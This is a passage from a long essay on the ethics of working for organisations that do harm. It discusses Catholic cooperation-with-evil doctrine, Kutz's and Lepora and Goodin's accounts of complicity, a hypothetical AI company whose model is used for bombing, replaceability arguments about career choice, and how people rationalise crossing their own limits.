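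The exceptions people thought of fit this description fairly well. Participants in the 63-person experiment found 33 exceptions to values they had called absolute, and 20 of these involved giving up some of a thing to save more of it, such as one species to save several. Earlier questions about such trades may have suggested the idea. In a separate experiment, 50 participants said an objectionable act would be acceptable for economic benefits in 11 per cent of cases, and to save a human life in 30 per cent.

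Someone who thinks every value has a price can reply that a life is worth more than the economic benefits people considered. These experiments can't rule that out, because they didn't test increasingly large sums. They also show that some people call a value absolute but drop it after a minute's thought, so calling a value absolute is weak evidence that it is. But the second description is better for a person like George. It explains why a higher salary doesn't sway him without requiring him to avoid every remote risk, and it allows him to change his mind for good reasons.

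Someone with a limit and someone with a price would reconsider for different reasons. An engineer with a limit like George's might take a defence job if she learned that the system only cleared landmines, but a larger bonus would not change her mind. Carla, who takes the weapons job once the salary is high enough, has a price, even if she sincerely believed until then that she didn't.

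## How complicity comes in degrees

Williams's integrity argument leaves open how designing a weapon differs from cooking lunch for the people who design it. Theologians and philosophers who write about complicity think that the more someone contributes to a wrong, and the more directly, the better her reason for doing the work must be.

### Cooperation with evil

According to CatholicBridge's *Christian Moral Principles*, Catholic discussion of complicity began with the question of how far a slave could help carry out a master's immoral plans before he had to refuse and accept some degree of martyrdom. Saint Alphonsus Liguori gave the doctrine its standard form in the eighteenth century. Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, traces Liguori's main distinction, between formal and material cooperation, to writers of the century before 1679.

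Helping a wrongdoer is formal cooperation, and always wrong, if the helper shares his bad intention. Otherwise it is material cooperation, which is sometimes permissible. Mominee and Bellocq (2023), in *Cooperation with Past Evil?*, explain how material cooperation varies. A person who helps a burglar pack the stolen jewels takes part in the theft itself, so her cooperation is immediate. A person who supplies keys to the house cooperates mediately, because the burglar still has to decide to use them. Mediate cooperation can be closer or more remote. A merchant who sells wine to a customer he knows will get drunk is fairly close to the drunkenness, while the grape-picker and the lorry driver are remote from it.

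A worker can share a bad intention without wanting the result. Farrell (2019), in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, imagines a car executive who orders a subordinate to fit devices that disguise the cars' emissions. The executive enjoys breaking the law, but the subordinate obeys only because she fears losing her job. Her cooperation would be merely material if formal cooperation required sharing his ultimate aims, but Farrell argues that one shared intention is enough, and both of them intend to have the devices installed. The sales department also helps the scheme, but its cooperation is material because selling cars is a separate activity from rigging them.

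Material cooperation needs a reason in proportion to the wrong. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Cooperation with Moral Evil* (2013) lists what to weigh: how grave the wrong is, how far the help is from it, how much the wrong depends on the help, and whether there are reasonable alternatives. Its examples come from medicine and concern acts that many readers won't think wrong, but the method applies to any wrong. In one example, a nurse with four children prepares patients for surgery, including some who will be sterilised. His work is close to what the Church regards as a serious wrong, but the center's ethicists think he may be justified in continuing if he would otherwise lose a job that was very hard to find.

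Flader (2013), in *They want me to clean at an abortion clinic?*, gives similar advice to a cleaner whose firm has won a contract with several clinics. Someone else would certainly clean them if he refused, so a weaker reason is enough to justify the work than if the abortions depended on him. Losing his job when another would be hard to find could be reason enough, but earning more money could not. So on Flader's view, pay can justify the work only when the worker needs it, and Carla, who takes the weapons job once the salary reaches $300,000, could not use the salary to defend her choice.

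### Joining in without making a difference

Judging people by their contributions is difficult when thousands cause a harm together and no individual affects it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz takes the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 as his main example. About 8,000 crewmen flew in 1,000 planes, and Levine points out in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that 999 planes would have killed just as many people. Each crewman could truthfully say that he neither affected nor controlled the outcome. If people are accountable only for harms they affect or control, nobody in the planes was accountable for the firestorm.

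Kutz rejects both conditions. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) quotes his alternative, the Complicity Principle, under which a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in the wrong they do or the harm they cause, "independently of the actual difference I make". To participate, she must intend to do her part in something a group does. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each acts for the sake of the picnic and can say afterwards that "we" had one. In the same way, a navigator who dropped no bombs can say that "we" bombed Dresden.

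Two of Kutz's examples are about ordinary technical jobs. One is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as consumer goods. He may dislike the company's aims, but Kutz holds that his constant interaction with it makes him complicit. The other is Miriam, who has pacifist leanings and works in a university laboratory, on Defense Department money, developing technology that will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she would not need to say so if she didn't already see herself as implicated.

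Pauer-Studer objects that this last step relies on Miriam's psychology. Some people deceive themselves so thoroughly that they feel no tension. She would ask instead whether a worker's description of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation that employs her. The legal philosopher John Gardner disagrees with Kutz about causation. He argues that accomplices do make a difference to the world, through what the main wrongdoers do.

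Kutz (2000) argues in *Complicitous Accountability* that participation is only a threshold, and that the right response to someone who has crossed it depends on that person's position. Levine, for example, would not accuse a Dresden crewman of homicide, but thinks he owes regret and self-scrutiny that someone at home in Iowa does not owe.

### A formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, put causation back at the centre. A contributor needn't join in the wrong or want it to happen, as long as she helps knowingly and willingly. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how much blame she then deserves:

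CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is her blameworthiness for complicity, and it depends on four factors.

| Factor | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Badness (BF) | How bad the main wrong is |
| Responsibility (RF) | Whether she acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing, and knew that what she contributed to was wrong |
| Contribution (CF) | How central her help was, how close to the wrong, how reversible and at what time; her part in the planning, and how responsive she was to the wrongdoer |
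| Shared purpose (SP) | How far her purposes overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strong they are, and how much they guide what she does |

A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery, but she is not responsible for it, and so not to blame. But someone who is culpably ignorant, meaning that she could and should have found out what her work was for, is as responsible as if she had known.

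A contribution is central if the wrong depends on it. A man who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution, because the murder would not happen without him. A second assassin, waiting in case the first one misses, makes a potentially essential contribution even if he never fires. Lepora and Goodin count a potentially essential contribution as enough for complicity. Their formula does not cover principals, who commit the wrong themselves.

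The formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation, because nobody has a scale for measuring closeness or shared purpose. Its second half also omits badness, so read literally, it would add as much blame for sharing a shoplifter's purpose as for sharing a murderer's, unless whoever scores the shared purpose allows for the difference.

The blame it describes is also only *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against what someone does without settling whether she should have done it. Lepora and Goodin are concerned with humanitarian aid workers, who may have to supply a warlord to keep other people from starving. They think the workers may be right to do this but should admit that they are contributing to a wrong. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) add that anyone who is complicit owes some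 response, such as challenging the practice, reducing her part in it, or openly explaining why she carries on.

### Four workers at one company

Suppose a company called Orrin makes phones and a general-purpose AI model, and sells the model to hospitals, banks and an air force. The air force uses the model to choose bombing targets. Suppose also that it knowingly bombs houses full of families to kill single low-ranking fighters, and that this is seriously wrong. Four of Orrin's employees know about the bombing, and none of them wants it. One engineer adapts the model for targeting. A researcher improves the general model, another engineer protects Orrin's phones from hackers, and a canteen worker cooks lunch for everyone.

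| Worker | Cooperation with evil | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting engineer | Forbidden if she builds the wrongful strikes into the system; otherwise needs a very strong reason | Accountable | Heavily to blame, or a principal |
| Researcher | Needs a good reason | Accountable, even if her work changes nothing | Depends on how central her work is and what she should have foreseen |
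| Phone-security engineer | Needs a modest reason | Accountable if the shared project is Orrin's whole business | Little or no blame |
| Canteen worker | Needs a modest reason, and her need for wages may supply it | The same as the phone-security engineer | Little or no blame |

The targeting engineer is the most complicit on all three accounts, but for Catholic theologians the kind of complicity depends on exactly what she builds. The National Catholic Bioethics Center counts setting up the procedure by which a specific immoral act will take place as formal cooperation. If she programs the system to recommend bombing men at home with their families, her cooperation is formal, and no need for the job could justify it. If she only improves how the system recognises vehicles, and officers later decide to bomb houses, her cooperation is material. Lepora and Goodin might consider her more than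 an accomplice. Reagle applies their categories to consultants who customise and install a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people, and concludes that the consultants are principals.

The researcher resembles another of Reagle's examples, a scientist who develops a better face-recognition algorithm and so contributes to later harm, but may not be blameworthy. Catholic theologians would stress the number of decisions between the researcher and a strike, since managers have to sell the model, the targeting engineer has to adapt it, and officers have to choose a house. Lepora and Goodin consider both that distance and how much the strikes depend on her. If the system works only because of her improvement, and adapting the model was easy, her contribution could be larger than the targeting engineer's.

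Suppose instead that the targeting engineer does contribute more. If the bombing has a badness of 100, both women have a responsibility of 1, and their contributions are 0.4 and 0.2, then the targeting engineer's blame is 40 and the researcher's is 20. If the researcher comes to share the air force's purpose, and we score that at 30, her blame rises to 50, which is more than her colleague's. A Catholic theologian would reach a similar verdict on different grounds, because the researcher's cooperation would now be formal.

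The accounts disagree most about the phone-security engineer. He resembles a cardiologist in one of the National Catholic Bioethics Center's examples. The cardiologist works at a hospital that performs abortions, and some of the revenue he brings in pays for them, but the good he does for patients and his need for a livelihood outweigh such distant help. The engineer can make a similar argument about keeping people's phones safe. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, his contribution is small if phone profits help to fund the model, and zero if they don't. Even if it is zero, he might be guilty of what Stanbury and colleagues call acquiescence. They describe a fertility doctor who never uses her clinic's unproven treatments but knows that her colleagues do and says nothing. They think she should respond in some way even though she isn't complicit.

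For Kutz, the answer depends on which shared project the phone-security engineer has joined. He has no part in the targeting contract, but he does his part in Orrin's business as a whole every day. The example of the control modules suggests that the broader project is the one that counts, since Kutz emphasises the engineer's dealings with the company there. But those modules went into land mines, and nothing the phone-security engineer makes goes into a bomb.

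Some technology workers see their employer's conduct as their own concern. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 31 per cent of the machine learning researchers surveyed said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. The question covered work by anyone in the organisation. Some people whose work was far from military projects have resigned, and Kutz's broader reading makes better sense of their decision than a measure of their causal contribution would.

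The broader reading also includes the canteen worker if Orrin employs her directly. Few people would put her in the same position as the phone-security engineer. Catholic theologians can explain why, even if the two are equally remote from the bombing, because he can probably find another job within a few months and she may not be able to. If Orrin did nothing but choose targets, though, her wages might not justify her working there. Catholic Answers' *Can a Catholic work in a hospital that does abortions* rules out any job, even as a janitor, at a health centre whose main activity or source of income is immoral. Flader is a little more lenient. He thinks nobody should take a permanent post at an abortion clinic, but would sometimes let an outside cleaner work there.

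### Research that feeds every use

The researcher is the hardest of the four to judge because she can't choose which uses to improve. If she makes the model better at interpreting images, it will be better at reading X-rays for hospitals and at finding targets for the air force, even if she is thinking only of the hospitals.

Trusilo (2024) argues in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* that people who build civilian AI are morally responsible for its reasonably foreseeable uses in conflict, whatever they intended. On this view, a researcher at Orrin can't excuse herself by saying that she never meant her work for the military, because the company already has an air force as a customer. But she can also foresee that doctors, teachers and fraudsters will use the model, and foreseeability alone doesn't determine how much responsibility she bears.

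She might answer by comparing the uses. If the air force is one customer among thousands and the model helps to save many patients, a Catholic theologian could accept saving them as a proportionate reason. Someone with a strong participation motive might not, because the lives saved in hospitals wouldn't change the fact that she helped to choose the houses.

She has another defence if Orrin's contract prohibits targeting and the company checks compliance, because the air force could then use her work to bomb families only by breaking the agreement. She lacks that defence if Orrin accepts "any lawful use" terms, which let a government use the model for whatever it considers legal. Trusilo recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities from several perspectives, embedding digital watermarks in them, and monitoring and reporting their use in conflict. A single researcher can't do most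 of this, but she can press her employer to do it and treat a refusal as a reason to leave.

In Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, the theologian Charles Camosy defends the AI company Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In his view, people who make a powerful technology keep a moral relationship to how others use it, even after they have sold it.

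The researcher's distance from the harm may also make their influence look smaller than it is. The researcher improves every copy of the model, while the targeting engineer serves one customer. Orrin can cancel the contract and withdraw the targeting software, but it cannot take back a research method that its competitors have copied. Lepora and Goodin's contribution factor includes reversibility, so general research can be worse in that respect than work on a particular weapon.

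### If everyone is complicit

If a cook can be complicit in a bombing, it is hard to think of a job that rules out complicity. Banks lend to polluters, farmers feed soldiers, and accountants help unpleasant clients stay in business. Watt (2021), in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, calls cooperation in wrongdoing "an everyday matter for all of us" and gives the example of a householder whose workman wants cash so that he can avoid tax. *Complicity at a distance* quotes Hannah Arendt's maxim, "Where all are guilty, nobody is", on the danger that a charge that applies to everyone may lose its force.

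One reply is that contributing to a wrong is often permissible. Commonweal argues that paying taxes is defensible because taxpayers are under considerable duress and remote from any unjust policy their money supports. The Vatican (2020) reasoned similarly about Covid-19 vaccines developed with cell lines from aborted fetuses. It held that people who took them cooperated only remotely and passively, and that the danger of the pandemic removed any duty to refuse. EWTN's *Co-operation In Evil* goes further, suggesting that avoiding institutions merely because they do some wrong may be a sin of omission, since those institutions also do good.

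Collins and de Haan offer another reply in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*. They separate the scope of a person's blame, which is how many of the group's acts she shares the blame for, from its degree, which is how much blame she deserves. The canteen worker might therefore have some connection to everything Orrin does and still deserve almost no blame for any of it. Kutz can say something similar, because he lets the response to each participant vary. He could expect the targeting engineer to resign and the canteen worker only to care about what the company does.

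These replies disagree about whether someone whose contribution is justified still owes the victims anything. The theologian Albino Barrera, whose work Farrell discusses, extends Kutz's account to the whole economy, arguing that people who take part in a market are complicit in its harms, however little they add, because they intend to profit from the system and keep it going. If they could not easily have prevented the harm, they are blameworthy only if they do nothing to ease it. Farrell prefers the Catholic principle because it allows someone with a good enough reason to help a wrongdoer materially without being responsible for the harm. On Farrell's view, the canteen worker would owe the victims nothing if her reason were good enough, while on Barrera's she would still owe them something, though perhaps no more than a donation or a complaint to her manager.

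Farrell's answer is less demanding, but it makes Kutz's problem harder to solve. Orrin might employ 5,000 people, each with a family to support and a job that does some good. If all but the targeting team have sufficient reasons, almost nobody has a duty to object, and the air force gets its model. Under Barrera's answer, each of them would still have a small duty to the people in the houses, and they could meet it together by asking Orrin to change the contract.

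## The view that taking the job can be harmless or useful

Someone who accepts a job at a harmful organisation may say that her decision hurts nobody, because the employer would have hired another person to do the same work. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, arguing in 2002 that Britain should keep exporting weapons because otherwise "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". If another person would have done her job and caused just as much harm, she earns her salary without adding to the harm. If she would do the work less harmfully than that person, she does some good by taking the job.

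### Making no difference

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) considers this reasoning using the example of a scientist who thinks his country should not be developing chemical weapons, but takes a job developing them because somebody else would if he didn't. Glover acknowledges that the scientist is hard to refute if consequences determine whether actions are right or wrong. But a hired killer or a gas-chamber supervisor could make the same argument, and few people would take it seriously from them.

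Glover accepts the scientist's approach to ethics and looks for consequences the scientist has overlooked. If he refused the job, he could look for more useful research, which the person who took the job instead might never have done. A refusal on moral grounds might also make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant would only complain about the job market. He could also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. A little-known scientist with a large family and almost no chance of finding other work might have better reasons to accept than to refuse.

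MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, goes further and argues that taking such a job is often the better choice. In his example, a graduate named Sophie could save ten lives a week by working at a charity, but the next candidate would save nine, so hiring Sophie saves one more life a week. He applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, it will probably emit no more carbon dioxide than it would have with someone else in her post. It might emit less, because she cares about emissions and the typical engineer there does not. If she also gives away much of her salary, some people benefit and nobody is worse off. MacAskill thinks that the world's poorest people, if they were well informed, would ask her to take the job.

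MacAskill also denies that taking such a job must betray a person's principles. He grants for the sake of argument that George, the chemist in Williams's story, had a strong reason to refuse. But he argues that a climate campaigner who opposes oil companies because she cares about people and the environment would be making a mistake if she refused an oil job that let her do more for both. In his view, integrity would require her to revise her narrower commitment to opposing oil companies. His example is Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. The example is good evidence that a person can work for an organisation he opposes without losing his integrity, but it doesn't show whether the firm did more or less harm because Engels worked there.

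### Calculating the harm added

The replaceability argument can be written as a subtraction:

harm added = harm with her in the post − (probability of a replacement × harm the replacement would do)

Suppose an engineer would do 100 units of harm a year in a job. If she refuses it, there is a 0.9 probability that someone else takes it and does 95 units. The expected harm would then be 85.5 units (0.9 × 95), so by accepting she adds 14.5, about a seventh of the harm she appears to do. If she could reduce the job's harm to 80 units by reforming it from inside, taking it would prevent 5.5 units of expected harm (85.5 − 80).

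| Probability of a replacement | Harm the replacement would do | Harm added if she does 100 | Harm added if she does 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95 | 5 | −15 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 14.5 | −5.5 |
| 0.8 | 95 | 24 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 | 120 | −8 | −28 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 37 | 17 |

The reformer's case is fragile. It fails if the probability of a replacement is below about 84 per cent rather than the assumed 90, if the replacement would do less than about 89 units of harm rather than 95, or if she achieves less than about 70 per cent of the reform she planned. Nobody choosing a job knows these numbers that accurately. The argument is much less fragile when the likely replacement is far worse, as George's rival was. If the replacement would do 120 units of harm, the engineer prevents harm even without reforming anything.

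A negative result shows only that accepting does less harm than leaving the post to others. The engineer might do still more good in a different job. The subtraction also compares only one worker with one replacement. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the Simple Analysis and criticises it for leaving out the chain of job changes that hiring sets off. The replacement leaves a job or turns one down, somebody else fills that one, and so on. If the engineer's replacement would have come from a hospital software company, her acceptance keeps him there, which is a benefit the formula omits. If he would have come from a rival weapons company, her acceptance leaves him building weapons.

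### Whether someone else would do the work

Economists can say something about the probability of a replacement. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many jobs an industry gains when one more person becomes willing to work in it. The extra applicant pushes wages down very slightly. Employers respond by creating more jobs, and some other workers respond by going elsewhere. A refusal works the other way round: it raises the industry's labour costs, which attracts some replacements and makes some posts too expensive to fill. One person's effect is tiny, but if 1,000 refusals would leave an industry 500 workers short, each refusal costs it half a worker on average. In the standard model:

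workers lost per refusal = elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

The elasticity of demand is how strongly employers cut hiring when wages rise, and the elasticity of supply is how readily workers move into the industry when wages rise. If the two are equal, the industry loses half a worker for each person who refuses a job. Supply would have to be nine times as elastic as demand for the probability of replacement to be 0.9.

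That is probably too high for an ordinary labour market. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn uses this model to argue that replacement is usually partial. Benjamin Todd, in a comment on the essay, agrees that an extra worker typically creates between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job, so the probability of a replacement is also between 0.2 and 0.8. On those figures, the engineer in the example adds between 24 and 81 units of harm, and still adds between 4 and 61 after her reforms.

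The probability that someone else would fill the job varies widely between occupations. Where the number of places is fixed, as with training places for British barristers, a refusal changes almost nothing because another applicant gets the place. 80,000 Hours guesses that banking and consultancy gain less than half a job per extra worker, since people move in and out of them easily. Workers with rare skills are much harder to replace. Kuhn says that Jane Street, a trading firm, hires everyone it can find who is good enough, so a qualified person who declines leaves it one worker short. Paul Christiano replies in the comments that the firm's standard for "good enough" depends on how many people want to work in finance, and would fall if fewer did. If he is right, Jane Street would make up part of the loss by lowering its standard.

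An employer can also fill a vacancy quickly and still leave the industry a worker short. If Anduril hired its machine learning engineer from another weapons company, that company would have one engineer fewer. The replacement may be less capable, too. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that the person offered a job is the employer's first choice and often much better than the second. This is a reason to think that she matters more in charity work than the replaceability argument implies, but it also means that she may do more damage in harmful work than her replacement would. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. The answer would give the engineer in the example a better figure than a guess of 0.9.

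### Reform from inside

MacAskill's most striking example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler used the money to save 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an evil organisation has to explain why people admire him.

MacAskill's *Doing Harm Through Law?* applies the idea to a more ordinary job, that of a corporate lawyer who helps a drug company stop the sale of cheap generic medicines. By warning her firm about bad publicity, she might persuade it to drop the cases that would hurt poor patients most. MacAskill argues that if she does less harm than her replacement would have, she has a moral reason to take the job, even if she donates nothing and earns no more than she would elsewhere. People who join AI companies to make their systems safer often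 rely on a similar argument.

Schindler controlled his factories, but most employees control very little. An engineer who deliberately works badly may lose her job, and even if she works well, she may have no say in how the customer uses what she makes. Senior staff have more influence. If each of a company's 1,000 employees does 100 units of harm, a manager who reduces the total by 2 per cent prevents 2,000 units, twenty times what one employee does.

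Glover considers a scientist who works as slowly as he can without being sacked, and worries that someone who lies all day at work will find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. The scientist might also become disgusted with himself, and Glover thinks people need some self-respect to behave morally at all.

Other insiders stop caring about the harm. MacAskill concedes that people in lucrative professions may absorb their colleagues' values, and suggests that they declare their intentions publicly so that they would be embarrassed to abandon them. Suppose the engineer keeps the harm of her job at 80 units a year for two years, then adopts her colleagues' values and does the usual 100 for the next eight. Her average is 96, so she adds 10.5 units a year over the decade, even though she joined to prevent harm and did so at first.

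80,000 Hours treats reform as a possible exception to its advice against harmful work. Its example is someone who works at a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions or develop welfare standards for the whole industry. The benefits could plausibly be 100 times the harm. Doing this would be more acceptable in a role that doesn't involve hurting the animals directly, and 80,000 Hours urges anyone considering it to get advice from outsiders.

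### Donating the salary

Taking a well-paid job to give much of the money away is called earning to give. The donations may do good elsewhere, although they don't make the job itself less harmful. Most of that good would not happen without the donor, because the person who would otherwise have had Sophie's salary would probably have given away very little of it.

80,000 Hours considers someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 of it to the Against Malaria Foundation. It estimates that each dollar given there does as much good as giving $80 to randomly chosen Americans, which makes the donations worth $4 million a year, and that they save about seven lives. One rough estimate puts the damage that an average finance worker does to the American economy at $70,000 a year, so the benefits are more than 50 times the harm. But some jobs do much more harm than average, and 80,000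 Hours thinks that some of the bank executives who oversaw bad lending before the 2008 financial crisis did more harm than any donations from their salaries could have offset.

Someone weighing the good and harm of her own job has an incentive to underestimate the harm. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* adds that a donor can calculate how many lives her money saves and feel wholly responsible for saving them, while the harm from her work is hard to measure and she shares responsibility for it with thousands of colleagues.

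Even if taking the job does more good than harm, the people harmed are usually not the people helped. MacAskill agrees that a surgeon may not kill one patient to give her organs to five others, but he argues that many harmful jobs are different because the harm is a side effect. A trader who speculates on wheat may make food prices less stable for poor people, but she doesn't want that to happen, and she would take a harmless job if it paid as well. Her choice is more like bombing an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. He adds that the good must be much larger than the harm, since few people would accept 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians.

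The side-effect defence is weaker for someone who builds weapons. An engineer may want only the salary, but if her task is to make a missile hit people, she intends to make it hit them, much like the frightened subordinate in Farrell's car company.

MacAskill distinguishes lucrative careers that are "morally controversial", such as work in oil, arms and some kinds of finance, from "reprehensible" ones, such as contract killing and child trafficking, which he rules out. In the Uehiro Centre's essay, the author objects that replaceability doesn't justify this distinction, since drug cartels can also replace their staff and some drug lords have paid for schools and health centres. In a comment, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposes that reprehensible careers are those that involve inherently immoral acts, such as gross violations of people's rights. The author replies with an example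 in which ten killers each give the same victim a tenth of a lethal dose of poison. No dose would kill by itself, but the author considers all ten killers' jobs reprehensible.

*Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic* suggests the simpler test of avoiding work that is illegal or would be if the public knew what it involved. The test's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on a worker's own estimate of the harm. However, it would allow most legal weapons work, and the essay accepts that a law can be wrong.

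### Gaining experience

A person might also take a harmful job for what it will let her do later. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of joining a political campaign that one thinks harmful to make connections, and of working in a laboratory that develops dangerous biotechnology to be able to blow the whistle if something goes wrong. Her replacement would gain the same skills but might never use them for good, so the benefit, like that of a donation, depends on who takes the job.

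The benefit also comes later than the harm, and only if the engineer leaves or speaks out. If she adds 14.5 units of harm a year for four years, she has added 58 before she starts to offset any of it. 80,000 Hours notes that industries with bad reputations often shrink, which makes the skills less valuable, and that they are poor places to meet people who want to do good. An engineer who wants to learn machine learning can usually do so at a company she has no objection to. The case for a harmful job is stronger when the experience is available nowhere else, as it might be for a potential whistleblower.

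### Why 80,000 Hours advises against it

In its early years, 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill helped to found, used replaceability as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In 2015 it apologised for having sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view", in which a worker's direct effect was typically close to zero. Its later guide, which MacAskill co-wrote, says that taking a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the overall benefits seem greater. Weapons development is on its tentative list of jobs that probably do too much harm for donations to justify them.

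A harmful job can have consequences that people forget to count. It can damage the reputation of the worker and any movement she belongs to, wear down her motivation, and make the work seem acceptable to other people who have no plan to do good with it. She is also likely to overestimate the benefits, because someone who compares many options and picks the one that looks best will tend to pick one whose benefits she has overestimated. She should be especially suspicious if the choice also brings her money or status.

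The guide's other reasons apply even if her calculations are correct. The job might violate somebody's rights. She can't be certain that only consequences matter, and in a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only 24 per cent accepted or leaned towards that view. People who think her work is wrong may refuse to cooperate with her later. There is often a similar job that does no serious harm, such as venture capital instead of a more deceptive part of finance.

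The exceptions depend mainly on how far the benefits exceed the harm. 80,000 Hours thinks benefits about 100 times as large as the harm plausibly outweigh other moral objections. It puts the figure at 10 for people who care mostly about consequences and at 1,000 or more for people who put more weight on moral rules. Below that level, it also matters whether the worker would be harming people as a means to her goal, whether they consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits of two to five times its size may be enough. These figures are rough impressions of what philosophers think, and they assume the worker knows how large the harm and benefit are, which she almost never does.

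The engineer who prevents 5.5 units of harm by doing 80 herself falls far short of all these ratios. She would need to make large donations or achieve a much more ambitious reform to justify her job under this guide.

### When everyone reasons the same way

A weapons programme might have 100 posts and 1,000 qualified people who would accept one. The 100 engineers it hires build the weapons together, but each can truthfully say that if she refused, one of the other 900 would replace her. That is true only because the others are willing to take the job. If all 1,000 refused, there would be no programme.

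Glover doesn't think it helps to respond by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the question has to describe the engineer's situation properly: what if everyone accepted such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it? The answer is then that it would make no difference, just as with one engineer.

Glover does address people whose individual effect is tiny but real. He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. The bandits feel guilty about stealing a whole lunch each, so every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, but they all go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. An engineer whose refusal would slow a programme by a few hours should therefore take that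 delay into account, even if nobody would notice it.

This principle doesn't apply to an engineer whose refusal would change nothing. Kutz would still hold her accountable, because she takes part in what the group does. But Julia Nefsky argues that once we accept that someone's act makes no difference, it is hard to explain why they shouldn't do it by appealing to fairness or other non-consequentialist principles.

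The assumption that nothing would change may be wrong, because people influence each other. Glover calls these effects spirals. For example, a small party that wins a few votes looks more worth voting for, and so wins more. One engineer's refusal could similarly make the next refusal easier. If enough of the 900 candidates became unwilling to take the job, anyone who refused it would be less likely to be replaced. Glover admits that nobody can predict where a spiral will start, and that most people, unlike Bertrand Russell, have little influence.

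Glover also recognises a danger in spreading the argument. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that people who believed harmless participation was acceptable could use it to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. He replies that a principle can be correct even if it would be better not to advertise it.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Suppose a hit man is about to shoot someone and a bystander shoots the victim a moment earlier. The victim would have died anyway, so the bystander adds almost no harm, but 80,000 Hours points out that most non-consequentialists would still think he acted wrongly. Unruh argues in a doctoral thesis that behaviour can count as harming someone because it causally contributes to their bad condition, even if they would have been just as badly off without it. On that account, the engineer who reduces the harm of her job from 100 to 80 is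 still harming people, although they would be worse off overall if she refused it.

Glover is sceptical of this way of thinking. He calls it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's statement in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. This is a participation motive, and Glover objects that other people usually bear the harm when someone acts on it. If Jim, the botanist in Williams's other story, simply couldn't bring himself to shoot one captive to save nineteen, Glover would see an admirable trait that was too strong. He would be less forgiving if Jim refused because he wanted to preserve his integrity.

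MacAskill also uses the example of Jim, who makes nobody worse off because the captive he shoots would have died anyway. MacAskill acknowledges that few jobs are like that, because a different worker usually harms different people. The wheat trader makes different trades from the ones her replacement would have made, and some of the people who go hungry would have been fine if she had refused the job. MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one, and he thinks she acts rightly if she reduces the total harm. The person on the other track could accept that fewer people died and still object that the train was not heading for her until somebody diverted it.

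## The view that people adjust their limits to fit what they do

An engineer who decides that her replacement would do more harm than she would may have weighed the evidence fairly, or she may have wanted the job and looked for a way to justify taking it. Many sociologists and psychologists think people find such justifications easily. On this view, a limit that someone states before a job offer is a poor guide to what she will do after it, because she can justify one exception and then another without deciding to abandon the limit.

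The economists' formula for accepting a job can describe this if the salary can affect how bad the work seems. Carla's aversion is $200,000 and her alternative is worth $100,000, so she would sincerely say she won't build weapons for less than $300,000. Suppose the company offers her $150,000, and the prospect of the money leads her to think the work is only a quarter as bad as she had believed. She now subtracts only $50,000 for her aversion. The job is worth $100,000 to her, the same as her alternative, and she accepts it for half the salary she named. Ben also came to think the work was less bad, but he changed his mind by reading about the company's products, while Carla learned nothing new.

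### Excuses that come before the act

An early version of this view comes from research on teenage crime. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, argued against the theory that delinquents belong to a subculture in which stealing is right. Many delinquents felt guilty when they were caught, which they would have no reason to feel if they thought theft was right. They often admired honest people, and they had rules about whom they could rob, such as never stealing from friends. Sykes and Matza concluded that delinquents accept most of society's rules but allow themselves exceptions.

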